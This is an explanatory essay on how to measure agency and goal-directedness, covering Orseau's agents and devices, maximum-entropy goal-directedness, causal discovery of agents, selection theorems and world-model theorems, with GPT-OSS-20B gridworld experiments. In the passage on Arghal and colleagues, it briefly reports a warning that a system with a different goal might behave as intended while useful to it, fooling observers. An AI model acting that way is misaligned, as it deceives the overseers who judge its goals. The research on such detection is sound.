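Suppose the triangle has gone up to a wall, turned right and reached the magenta balloon. We then put it back at the start and move the balloon to the opposite corner. A device that goes up until it meets a wall and then turns right will repeat its path, while an agent that wants the balloon will go to the new corner. Both descriptions fit the first run, so an observer who picks the shorter one is guessing what the triangle will do in the second.

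The bet assumes that the triangle knows where the balloon is. A triangle that returns to the old corner may be a device or an agent with an out-of-date map. The agent mixture in the maze excludes the second possibility because its agents always know the map.

Two descriptions of equal length can also make different predictions. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as long as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner. It then makes a cool room even colder, which the rule predicts but the goal does not.

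Psychologists have run a similar test on rats since the 1940s (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). In one version, a rat enters a plus-shaped maze from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. "Turn right at the junction" and "go to the west arm" both fit every training run, and neither is clearly shorter. The experimenter then starts the rat from the south, where a right turn leads east. Most rats go west after a little training but turn right after a lot. What guides a rat can apparently change while its recorded behaviour stays the same, and no compression of the training runs would reveal the change.

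Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, to find its way through grids written as text. They reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the shortest path the same length, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. A description in terms of the goal predicts this result, whereas a memorised list of moves would fail on the altered grids.

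The model's mistakes fit the goal less well. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The agent model in *Agents and Devices* spreads errors evenly over the inferior moves, so this attraction would count as noise. Adding a weak preference for keys would lengthen the description of the goal but might shorten the whole description. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with a different goal could behave as intended when doing so is useful to it. More runs under the same conditions would then make the wrong description look better.

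### A planner counted as a device

The maze devices are too simple to plan. Orseau and colleagues also consider a mixture of all computable devices, in which a device has weight 2^(−ℓ) if its shortest program is ℓ bits long. This is a version of Solomonoff's universal prior. One of its programs is an interpreter that takes the description of an agent, works out the best moves and outputs them. If the interpreter is c bits long, any agent can be rewritten as a device at an extra cost of at most about c bits. Ignoring small constants,

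M_d ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g.

The odds in favour of an agent therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. If c were 10, the limit would be 1,024 to 1. A realistic planner needs a much longer program, so the limit is much higher. When the odds reach the limit, the agent and device descriptions contain the same planner, and the agent description is shorter only because the observer does not count the planner's length there.

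One remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises a device for the time its program takes to run. Planning is slow, so a device that plans gets a lower weight. But the agent mixture still has no penalty for planning, and Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They do not derive the factor of two, and a different factor would change the classification in close cases. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on how heavily the observer penalises planning.

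### Agency relative to a frame

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on commitments by the observer, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition, they argue, needs a decision that the system itself does not settle:

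- The boundary around a person using a stick may include the stick or leave it out.
- Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, unless the observer has a principle that excludes such goals.
- A fixed rule is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

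These decisions can greatly change the result in the maze. If the observer had expected only one moving object in a thousand to be an agent, the odds of 940 to 1 would have been roughly even. If the devices could sense the direction of the magenta balloon, "move towards magenta" would be a short reaction, and the agent description would lose much of its advantage. Goodman describes the same difficulty with an early rat experiment that used a single landmark. Rats that ran towards the landmark counted as having learned a place, but they may only have learned to run towards a cue.

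Choosing the list of goals is another such decision. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain number of minutes. A list of four balloons avoids this question by leaving out more specific goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

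Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and have not yet defined frames formally or proved their claim. Their examples show that verdicts can change with the frame. They are less convincing when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, because some frames predict better than others, and they themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes this approach to a slime mould that finds the shortest path to food. Control theorists model the mould with feedback equations, while developmental biologists attribute goals to its parts. Hallgren treats these descriptions as different compressions of the same behaviour, each useful for different predictions. If they predict different responses to a blocked path, an experiment can decide between them.

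An experiment cannot settle the list of options in the same way, because the list depends on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Orseau and colleagues treat the triangle's outputs as four moves. If the triangle were a robot and the observer counted its motors as part of the environment, its outputs would be electrical signals, and the agent model would have to calculate the value of each signal instead of each move.

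## A mouse, some cheese and a causal test for goals

A causal network makes the boundary between agent and environment explicit, because the modeller names one variable as the system's output and draws arrows from it to whatever it affects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses such a network to score how well a goal predicts a system's output.

The example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or the right end, each with probability ½. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves left or right. The network has three variables: the side the cheese is on (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). Arrows run from S to D, and from both S and D to T. Each variable has a table of probabilities given its causes, and the table for D is the mouse's policy. At this stage D is a variable like the others,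 and the network doesn't mark it as a choice.

### Scoring the mouse

Suppose we want to test the idea that the mouse is after the cheese. We give it a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and ask what behaviour this predicts. Real animals make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Their measure of randomness is entropy, hence the name maximum entropy goal-directedness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

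π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of move d when the cheese is on side s. With β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets closer to perfect. The score is then

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(D | S)] − ln(1/n),

where n is the number of possible moves and the average is over what the mouse actually does. Since a log probability is also a description length, the score is the number of nats that the goal saves compared with guessing.

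If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that predicts it best does too, which requires e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8. This gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The policy's average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½ = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, because a policy with infinite β predicts every move with certainty and has a log score of 0.

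Doubling the utilities leaves the result at 0.19, because the best β halves. Fixing β at 1 would be simpler, but a mouse that never misses would then have a log score of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, although both describe the same preferences.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score for one decision lies between 0 and ln n. It cannot be negative because random behaviour is always one of the candidate policies. The upper limits add up over several decisions, so a larger problem can provide more evidence of a goal.

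If the mouse's move doesn't affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy is a coin toss, so the score is exactly 0. The mouse therefore can't be goal-directed towards the weather, even if it always turns left before rain.

The rescaling result holds for negative multipliers too, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by treating the score as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. For anyone who wants to separate the two cases, they suggest adding a minus sign to the score when a policy does worse than chance. Even then, the avoidance would fit either a mouse that dislikes cheese or one that likes it but reliably goes the wrong way.

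### Goals that fit too well

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, and these scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy for the four-square goal always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the real one did. Searching for the best-fitting goal may therefore not recover the one a system was trained on.

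The result also depends on which variable the modeller treats as the target. If the target is the system's own output, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, as with the lamp whose goal was to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding outputs from the target. For the same reason, they think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

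Excluding outputs does not rule out a rock that happens to block a pipe. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as an output with ten possible values, only one of which stops the water. The rock has the only optimal "policy", so it gets the maximum score of ln 10, about 2.3. To rule it out, we have to ask what the rock would do if the pipe were different.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

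The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it headed for with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Each of the three variables (the direction the mouse sets off in, its final position and whether it gets the cheese) has an attached variable called its mechanism. The mechanism for direction is the mouse's decision rule, for position it is the chance of slipping, and for getting the cheese it is where the cheese usually lies. The experimenter changes either the chance of slipping or the cheese's usual location, keeping the other fixed. She lets the mouse learn the new conditions over many trials and records the rule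 it settles on. If the rule has changed, she draws an arrow to it from the mechanism she changed.

The table gives the chance of getting the cheese under various conditions.

| Conditions the mouse has learned | Set off right | Set off left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse usually slips to the other side | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse always ends up on the right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
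| A coin toss decides whether it gets the cheese | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mouse originally sets off right. It switches to left if the cheese is usually on the left or if the mouse usually slips on the ice, so both mechanisms get an arrow to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. If the mouse always ends up on the right, whichever way it sets off, moving the cheese no longer changes its rule. The mouse was therefore adapting because of the effects of its movement, and Kenton and colleagues classify the direction as a decision. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only because it affected whether the mouse got the cheese. They classify getting the cheese as the utility.

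The entropy score can't distinguish between the mouse's position and the cheese as possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system affects one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. A mouse that always heads right scores 0.69 for both its position and the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that every agent adopts an optimal policy after every change and doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason. The proof therefore assumes that the world contains optimisers, but the experimenter's instructions do not mention choosing.

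The procedure can also correct a mistaken diagram. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor acts on those estimates. If a modeller draws only the critic as an agent, the diagram wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues work out how each part would respond to changed mechanisms and find two agents, because the critic adapts to the environment and the actor adapts to the critic. They also accept a coarser diagram that shows the whole system as one agent.

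So the number of agents and which variable counts as the decision both depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left out the direction in which the mouse sets off, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the decision. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model of a mouse contains an agent if some of its variables are labelled mechanisms, but not otherwise. Repeated trials partly answer this objection, because a change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials and the mouse can learn about it, but they don't help with a system that runs only once.

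The entropy score doesn't need mechanisms, but it covers only the conditions the system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions might fix this, which would make their measure more like that of Kenton and colleagues.

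### An experimenter in place of the agent

Neither account requires the mouse to pick anything, but both require somebody to set its movement from outside. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, we never observe what happens when it walks away, yet the score uses the expected utility of walking away. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that observation is not enough and that someone must be able to run other policies in the environment. In the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter overrides the mouse's movement to find out what it affects. These interventions supply the output counterfactuals that the mouse's policy leaves out. Adaptation is an input counterfactual about a mouse that learns, because it concerns which rule the mouse would follow if its earlier trials had gone differently.

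This helps because it is hard to investigate whether the mouse could have gone left, but anyone can put it on the left and see what happens. The problem of free choice doesn't move to the experimenter either, because she can use a coin flip to determine where the mouse goes, just as a lottery assigned the students to schools in Pearl's example.

The test requires someone to specify which variables an experimenter can set, and how. Kenton and colleagues assume a specified procedure for setting every variable, including mechanisms, and warn that a variable's causal relations are otherwise ill-defined. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show why such a procedure is hard to specify. They imagine a conversation in which Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar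 does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again until B is 5 and A keeps its usual distribution, and she takes this as proof that she was right. But she now counts an action as setting B to 5 only if it also leaves A's distribution unchanged, so her prediction would have come true even if B caused A.

The same dispute could arise over the mouse. Suppose the experimenter tilts the floor to send the mouse left, and the cheese slides left too. Someone who models the mouse's movement as having no effect on the cheese will say that the tilt moved both directly. That is plausible, but if their only reason for saying so is that the result contradicts their model, no result could ever count against the model.

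Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They list four attractive conditions on how real actions should correspond to interventions in a model, and show that any correspondence satisfying all four is circular. Under such a correspondence, every model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experimental test. They describe five non-circular alternatives, each of which must give up at least one of the conditions.

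Scientists often rely on background knowledge and experimental protocols to agree on which operations count as which interventions. People can write down and criticise these agreements, but the agreements have to come from outside the causal model. The claim that someone can set a variable also largely replaces the earlier claim that the agent can choose. This substitution doesn't help an agent working out its own next move, because it has no experimenter to move it.

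Even without an experimenter, we would still need output counterfactuals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare how likely a policy is to be drawn from those that are nearly optimal for random rewards with how likely it is to be drawn from all policies. To work out which policies are nearly optimal, they still need a table of where each action leads from each state.

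### At least two feasible policies

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) makes options part of the definition of agency. A system has agency only if at least two feasible policies would lead to measurably different futures outside it. A policy is feasible if the system has the resources to take the actions involved. The paper measures agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that someone could send to the outside world by varying the system's actions. A system with only one possible action scores 0 bits, however much it moves.

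Labelling the wrong variable as the action can make a system appear to have agency when it has none. In one of Tsiokos's examples, an external schedule determines what happens next and the system's actions have no effect. The result is 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's action, and 0 if the modeller treats it as part of the environment. Tsiokos acknowledges that the method assumes a list of actions and does not discover it.

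Empowerment does not reintroduce choice, because it does not depend on what the system does. It is a maximum over all the ways of feeding actions in, so a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always goes left have the same empowerment if the same moves are available to both. A parked car with a full tank would score fairly high on this measure alone, so Tsiokos also requires that the system can maintain itself. In a small simulated world where actions had costs, removing the repair action left no state from which any policy could guarantee the system's survival, and Tsiokos then counts its empowerment as 0. The two feasible policies describe what an outsider could do with the system's controls, so a fully deterministic system can satisfy the requirement.

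### Changing the grid for a language model

Experimenters have much more control over a simulated grid than over a live mouse. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 300 random grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six obstacle densities. The model attempted each grid ten times, and a run failed if it had not reached the goal within 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The model's performance stayed much the same when they reflected and rotated grids.

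They compared each grid with its altered copy and found no statistically significant difference in the success rate or the share of optimal moves (the lowest p-value was 0.18). The share of optimal moves did fall as the grids got harder, from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

Reflecting a grid changes what the model sees but not what each move does, so it tests an input counterfactual. The grids with keys come closer to the definition in *Discovering Agents*. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the key was useless and the model usually left it alone. Its behaviour changed substantially when the effect of an action changed. Unlike a reinforcement learning policy that adapts only after retraining, a language model can learn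 about the change from its prompt without any update to its weights, so it may count as an agent by this definition.

The adaptation was incomplete, though. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which Arghal and colleagues tentatively attribute to an association in its training data between keys and progress in games. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but there were at most 100 pairs of runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

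Some wrong moves may come from the language model having a wrong map of the grid and not from a different goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, and it identified roughly 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The reconstruction is imprecise, particularly about walls, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many mistakes a faulty map explains.

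Researchers can also extract a map that the model does not use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying them at a single layer did not change the next move in any of 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once changed it, but only at some positions in the text. The experimenters could therefore read the goal's approximate position from one layer, but they did not find a way to set it there.

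## What selection leaves behind: selection theorems and world models

Natural selection favoured animals that could find food long before anyone tested animals by controlling their movements. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed using facts about selection to learn what agents are like. A selection theorem derives some property of agents from the assumption that evolution, machine-learning training or a market has selected them across a broad class of environments. A good one would explain why agents have goals or models of the world without first assuming that they choose.

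Wentworth calls these properties the agent's type signature. It covers which components an agent has, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to the physical system underneath. Most selection theorems settle a small part of this and assume the rest. Wentworth also suggests starting from biology. Animals that stay in one place, for example, usually don't develop brains, and a general theorem might explain why.

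### Variants in place of options

Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two variants of mouse and, for simplicity, each mouse reproduces alone and passes on its variant. Mice of the first variant leave 1.2 offspring each on average and mice of the second leave 1.0, so the ratio of first to second grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or 6.19 to 1, and the fitter variant makes up about 86% of the population. After twenty generations it makes up over 97%.

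In the textbook model, 1.2 and 1.0 would be the expected utilities of two options. The agent would take the first, so the second figure would describe something that never happens. Here both figures describe real mice, whose offspring a biologist can count. No mouse has to compare anything or be able to behave like the other variant.

If wᵢ is the average number of offspring of variant i, its share after n generations is

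exp(n · ln wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(n · ln wⱼ).

This has the same form as the noisy policies that MacDermott and colleagues used to score goal-directedness, with the number of generations in place of β and ln w in place of expected utility. So the population looks like an increasingly reliable chooser over time, although no individual mouse changes what it does.

Real variants can also stand in for some output counterfactuals. If the first variant looks for food at night and the second by day, the second variant's number of offspring suggests how a night mouse would have done by day. This only works if the variants are otherwise alike. If the day mice also have poor eyesight, the comparison has the same flaw as one between Pearl's students who picked their own schools. The number of offspring per mouse may also change as a variant spreads, since there may not be enough food at night for every mouse.

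Selection doesn't always favour the strategy with the highest average payoff. One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. Suppose bettors repeatedly stake a fixed fraction of their money, at even odds, on an event with probability 0.6. Staking 60% increases expected wealth by 12% per bet, while staking 20% increases it by only 4%. But if the event happens in 60 of 100 bets, £100 becomes about 2p for the bettor who stakes 60% and about £750 for the one who stakes 20%. Staking 20% maximises expected growth in the logarithm of wealth. After many bets, the people who still have money will mostly be those who bet as if they were maximising that quantity.

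Machine learning fits this picture less neatly. Gradient descent usually trains a single network. At each step it calculates how the error would change if the network's parameters were slightly different, then adjusts them to reduce the error. Calculus can supply these counterfactuals without anyone running the altered networks, because the error is a known function of the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the effects of actions are often unknown, so the system produces real variants by trying different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent.

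### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one.

The Good Regulator theorem of 1970 is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, and that even this requires several strong assumptions. A regulator that took the same action in every state would have a deterministic policy, but it would hardly count as a model.

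The paper's own setting is an environment with a finite number of states, in which action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. Its depth is the number of subgoals. A composite goal offers alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The agent is a policy that takes the goal and the history as inputs.

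The agent does not have to be optimal. It only has to satisfy a regret bound, which for every goal up to depth n requires

P(success | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(success | π′),

where π is the agent's policy and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

According to the theorem, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

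√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.25 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 401. For very rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability, so the agent may know little about unlikely events.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table listing the right response to every goal and history would also satisfy it.

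### Recovering the probabilities

We can see how the proof works by putting a robot on the icy floor where the mouse was. When the robot sets off right from the middle square, it slips to the left with probability 0.25, but we don't know this figure. We give it a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Beep, then set off right from the middle ten times and slip at most k times.
- Flash a light, then set off right from the middle ten times and slip more than k times.

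The robot's first response commits it to one alternative. When k is 1, the first alternative has a probability of 0.244, so an optimal robot flashes. When k is 2, the probability is 0.526, so it beeps. We raise k from zero and record the value at which the response changes, which is the median number of slips. The estimate is that value minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, or 0.15 here. This estimate is rough, but with 100 attempts the response changes at 25 slips and the estimate is 0.245.

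Imperfect robots are less informative. If δ is 0.1, the robot may flash when k is 2, because the 0.474 probability of succeeding that way is still more than 90% of 0.526. The change would then come at 3, giving an estimate of 0.25, which happens to be exactly right in this case. In general, though, a larger δ makes the point of change less certain.

We need only the robot's first response to each goal, which is an input counterfactual, so we don't have to run the robot across the ice. From these responses we can work out how often setting off right would lead to the left square, which is an output counterfactual. The robot's policy contains this information only because the regret bound limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one on the actual floor.

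We still have to know that the bound holds. To check it directly, we would need to know how well the best policy does, which depends on the probability we are trying to estimate. More realistically, we would infer that the robot is competent from its record on other goals.

The bound also explains why the recovered world is less arbitrary than the ones McGregor and colleagues could attribute to a lamp. They had to attribute both the goal and the world, whereas here we supply the goals and measure success in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does well only when judged by its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong.

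*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot either to slip on its first attempt or to make several attempts in a row without slipping. Four clean attempts have a probability of 0.316, which is higher than the 0.25 probability of a slip, while five have a probability of 0.237. An optimal robot will therefore aim for four clean attempts but not five. From these two responses alone, we can infer that the probability of slipping is between 0.245 and 0.276.

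For goals that must succeed on the very next step, the agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals gives no useful bound on the probabilities. The same policy would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, and the probabilities in such a world could be anything.

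### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound for any useful value of δ.

The procedure still worked well on average. For each amount of training, Richens and colleagues found the greatest goal depth at which the agents' average regret was at most 0.04. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

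Asking the same agents about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. With 10,000 steps of training, the average error fell from 0.066 for goals up to depth 10 to 0.034 for goals up to depth 50, then levelled off at about 0.031. With 500 steps, it never fell below about 0.155, even at depth 600. This makes sense, since asking about deeper goals can't reveal knowledge that the agent lacks.

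The agents in this experiment had explicit models, which they had learned from the random steps and used for planning. The procedure was given only their policies, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover a model that exists. It isn't evidence that systems trained without an explicit model develop one. Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem for that claim.

### Changing the world instead of the goal

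In an earlier theorem, the environment varies and the goal stays fixed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, show that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The result holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, with only finely tuned exceptions. A slightly suboptimal agent's model is slightly wrong, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small.

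The proof also uses the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above one half. We tell the agent that we will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If r is the natural chance of rain, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r. An agent that starts carrying its umbrella when q reaches 0.375 must be treating r as 0.2.

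Richens and Everitt's result depends on the umbrella having no effect on the weather. It covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, such as predictions and classifications. The causal model describes the effects of our interventions on the weather, not the effects of the agent's own actions. The later theorem covers actions that change the world, but it recovers less about causes. If two features of a state always change together, the transition probabilities generally don't show which one causes the other. An agent may need to know this to cope with a changed environment, but not when only its goal changes.

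### The options that remain

Neither theorem requires the agent to pick anything, since the proofs use only the policy's responses. But the theorem about goals keeps most of the other parts of the textbook model. The regret bound compares the agent with the best of all possible policies, most of which nobody has ever followed. Actions are also free inputs to the transition probabilities, which are defined for every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes there. The environment's definition therefore already includes options and their outcomes.

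Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes one of these assumptions explicit. He proves similar results for agents whose regret is low on average, rather than on every goal. To conclude that the recovered probabilities are causal, he also has to assume that choosing an action is at least approximately equivalent to the intervention do(a).

This assumption can fail. Suppose the robot's operators send it right only on days when they have put grit on the ice. Their records will show few slips, but the robot would slip much more often if someone sent it right on a random day. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* states more generally that a model predicting outcomes from observed actions is "not automatically an interventional world model" (2026).

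Even the correct interventional probabilities leave some counterfactual questions open. Suppose the robot set off right and slipped, and we want to know whether it would have slipped if it had set off left. It certainly would have if a wet patch in the middle causes every slip, but the chance is 0.25 if slips in the two directions are independent. Both explanations fit the same transition probabilities, and Nayebi shows that in general we can't tell from these probabilities which is correct. An agent could therefore be optimal on all the test goals and still be unable to answer the question.

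Cifuentes's extension to partly hidden environments raises a further doubt about what the test goals measure. His theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the best policy answers the either-or question and then moves at random until it has made the required attempts. The agent only has to reason about which event is more likely. Competence at these goals is therefore very close to the ability to answer questions about the probabilities, so it is not very surprising that a competent agent encodes them.

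Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if faster success counts for more, or if we state the goals in terms of what the agent can observe. An agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal for such observation-based goals without knowing anything about the environment. His version for random policies also requires δ to be below one half, since a robot that answers every either-or question by tossing a coin gets at least half the best possible success rate.

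Nayebi completely separates the bet from the action in his version for hidden states. The agent bets on whether some event will happen, a fixed sequence of actions follows, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. It doesn't select the sequence, so a pure predictor could pass. He also proves that an agent with low regret must keep two histories distinct in memory when they call for opposite, confident bets. This result applies only to distinctions that the tests reward, so selection gives no reason to expect a model of anything else.

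### Strategies nobody tried

All of these theorems show that if an agent performs well, it has a certain structure. They don't show that evolution or training will produce an agent that performs well. Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem allows this, since it doesn't require the theorem to mention selection. Many show only that a strategy without the structure is dominated by another, meaning that the other does at least as well in every case and better in some. He then adds that he expects selection to favour the better strategy, all else equal.

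Whether it does depends on which variants exist. A third kind of mouse might leave 1.5 offspring on average, more than either of the others. If no mutation ever produces it, the population still ends up almost entirely made up of the 1.2 variant. If a mutation does produce it, and there is initially one new mouse for every million of the 1.2 variant, the new variant gains on the old by a factor of 1.25 per generation and needs about 62 generations to draw level. (This ignores the risk that the first few mutants die by accident.) The theorem about the better strategy is true throughout, but for most of that time it is a poor guide to what we would find in the population.

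Selection removes the need for output counterfactuals only when we compare variants that already exist, because we can observe what each strategy leads to. The regret bound takes a maximum over all policies, including ones nobody has tried, so it still requires a model of what would happen if someone tried them.

Another reason for caution is that the regret bound measures only success at goals and ignores the energy a brain uses. An animal with a slightly worse model and a much smaller brain could leave more offspring. The world-model theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out death and permanent damage, which natural selection depends on heavily.

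### Optimizing systems

AI researcher Alex Flint has proposed a description that needs no list of actions. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a smaller target set, even when disturbed along the way.

A simple example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with another positive number of similar size while the program is running, the program still ends up at about 1.414. A team of builders shut in with their materials is another, because they rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down overnight. Moving billiard balls are not an example, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

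The mouse population qualifies too. If a disease cuts the fitter variant to 1% of the population, that variant regains a majority in 26 generations, as long as each variant's number of offspring stays the same.

Flint considers the whole system without dividing it into an agent and an environment. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from losing a branch, but no part of it optimizes another part. Flint's account requires only counterfactuals about starting the system in a different state or disturbing it, and the system's own laws determine what would follow.

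This makes it the most choice-free account so far, but also one of the least informative about actions. We can use it to predict that a house will probably go up, but not to judge whether the builders would have done better to work in a different order. Flint distinguishes systems that are more like agents by whether a small change can give them a different target while leaving them just as robust. A small change to a robot's memory can do this, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to the top of a valley.

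Most of the criticism concerns the target set. Mathematicians study sets that attract nearby states, and these include many that nobody would call goals. For example, the temperature of a metal bar that is hot at one end tends to even out from a huge range of starting points. Allowing only targets that seem natural or interesting would exclude the bar, but then what counts as a goal would depend on the observer.

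The size of the basin also depends on the description. Adding a thousand irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero makes the basin enormously larger but leaves the target set the same size. But in a complete microscopic description of a closed system, the laws of physics don't carry a larger set of states into a smaller one. The builders' target set is small only because the description leaves out the heat they give off.

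Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, for example, will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. Several critics would therefore replace the target set with a utility function, which ranks all configurations. That would describe the traveller's goal, but we would then have to explain where the ranking comes from.

### How much the programme has delivered

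Wentworth expected most of the core ideas behind selection theorems to come together eventually in a few fundamental theorems, and he thought good enough selection theorems would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. He also admitted that the existing theorems had gaps.

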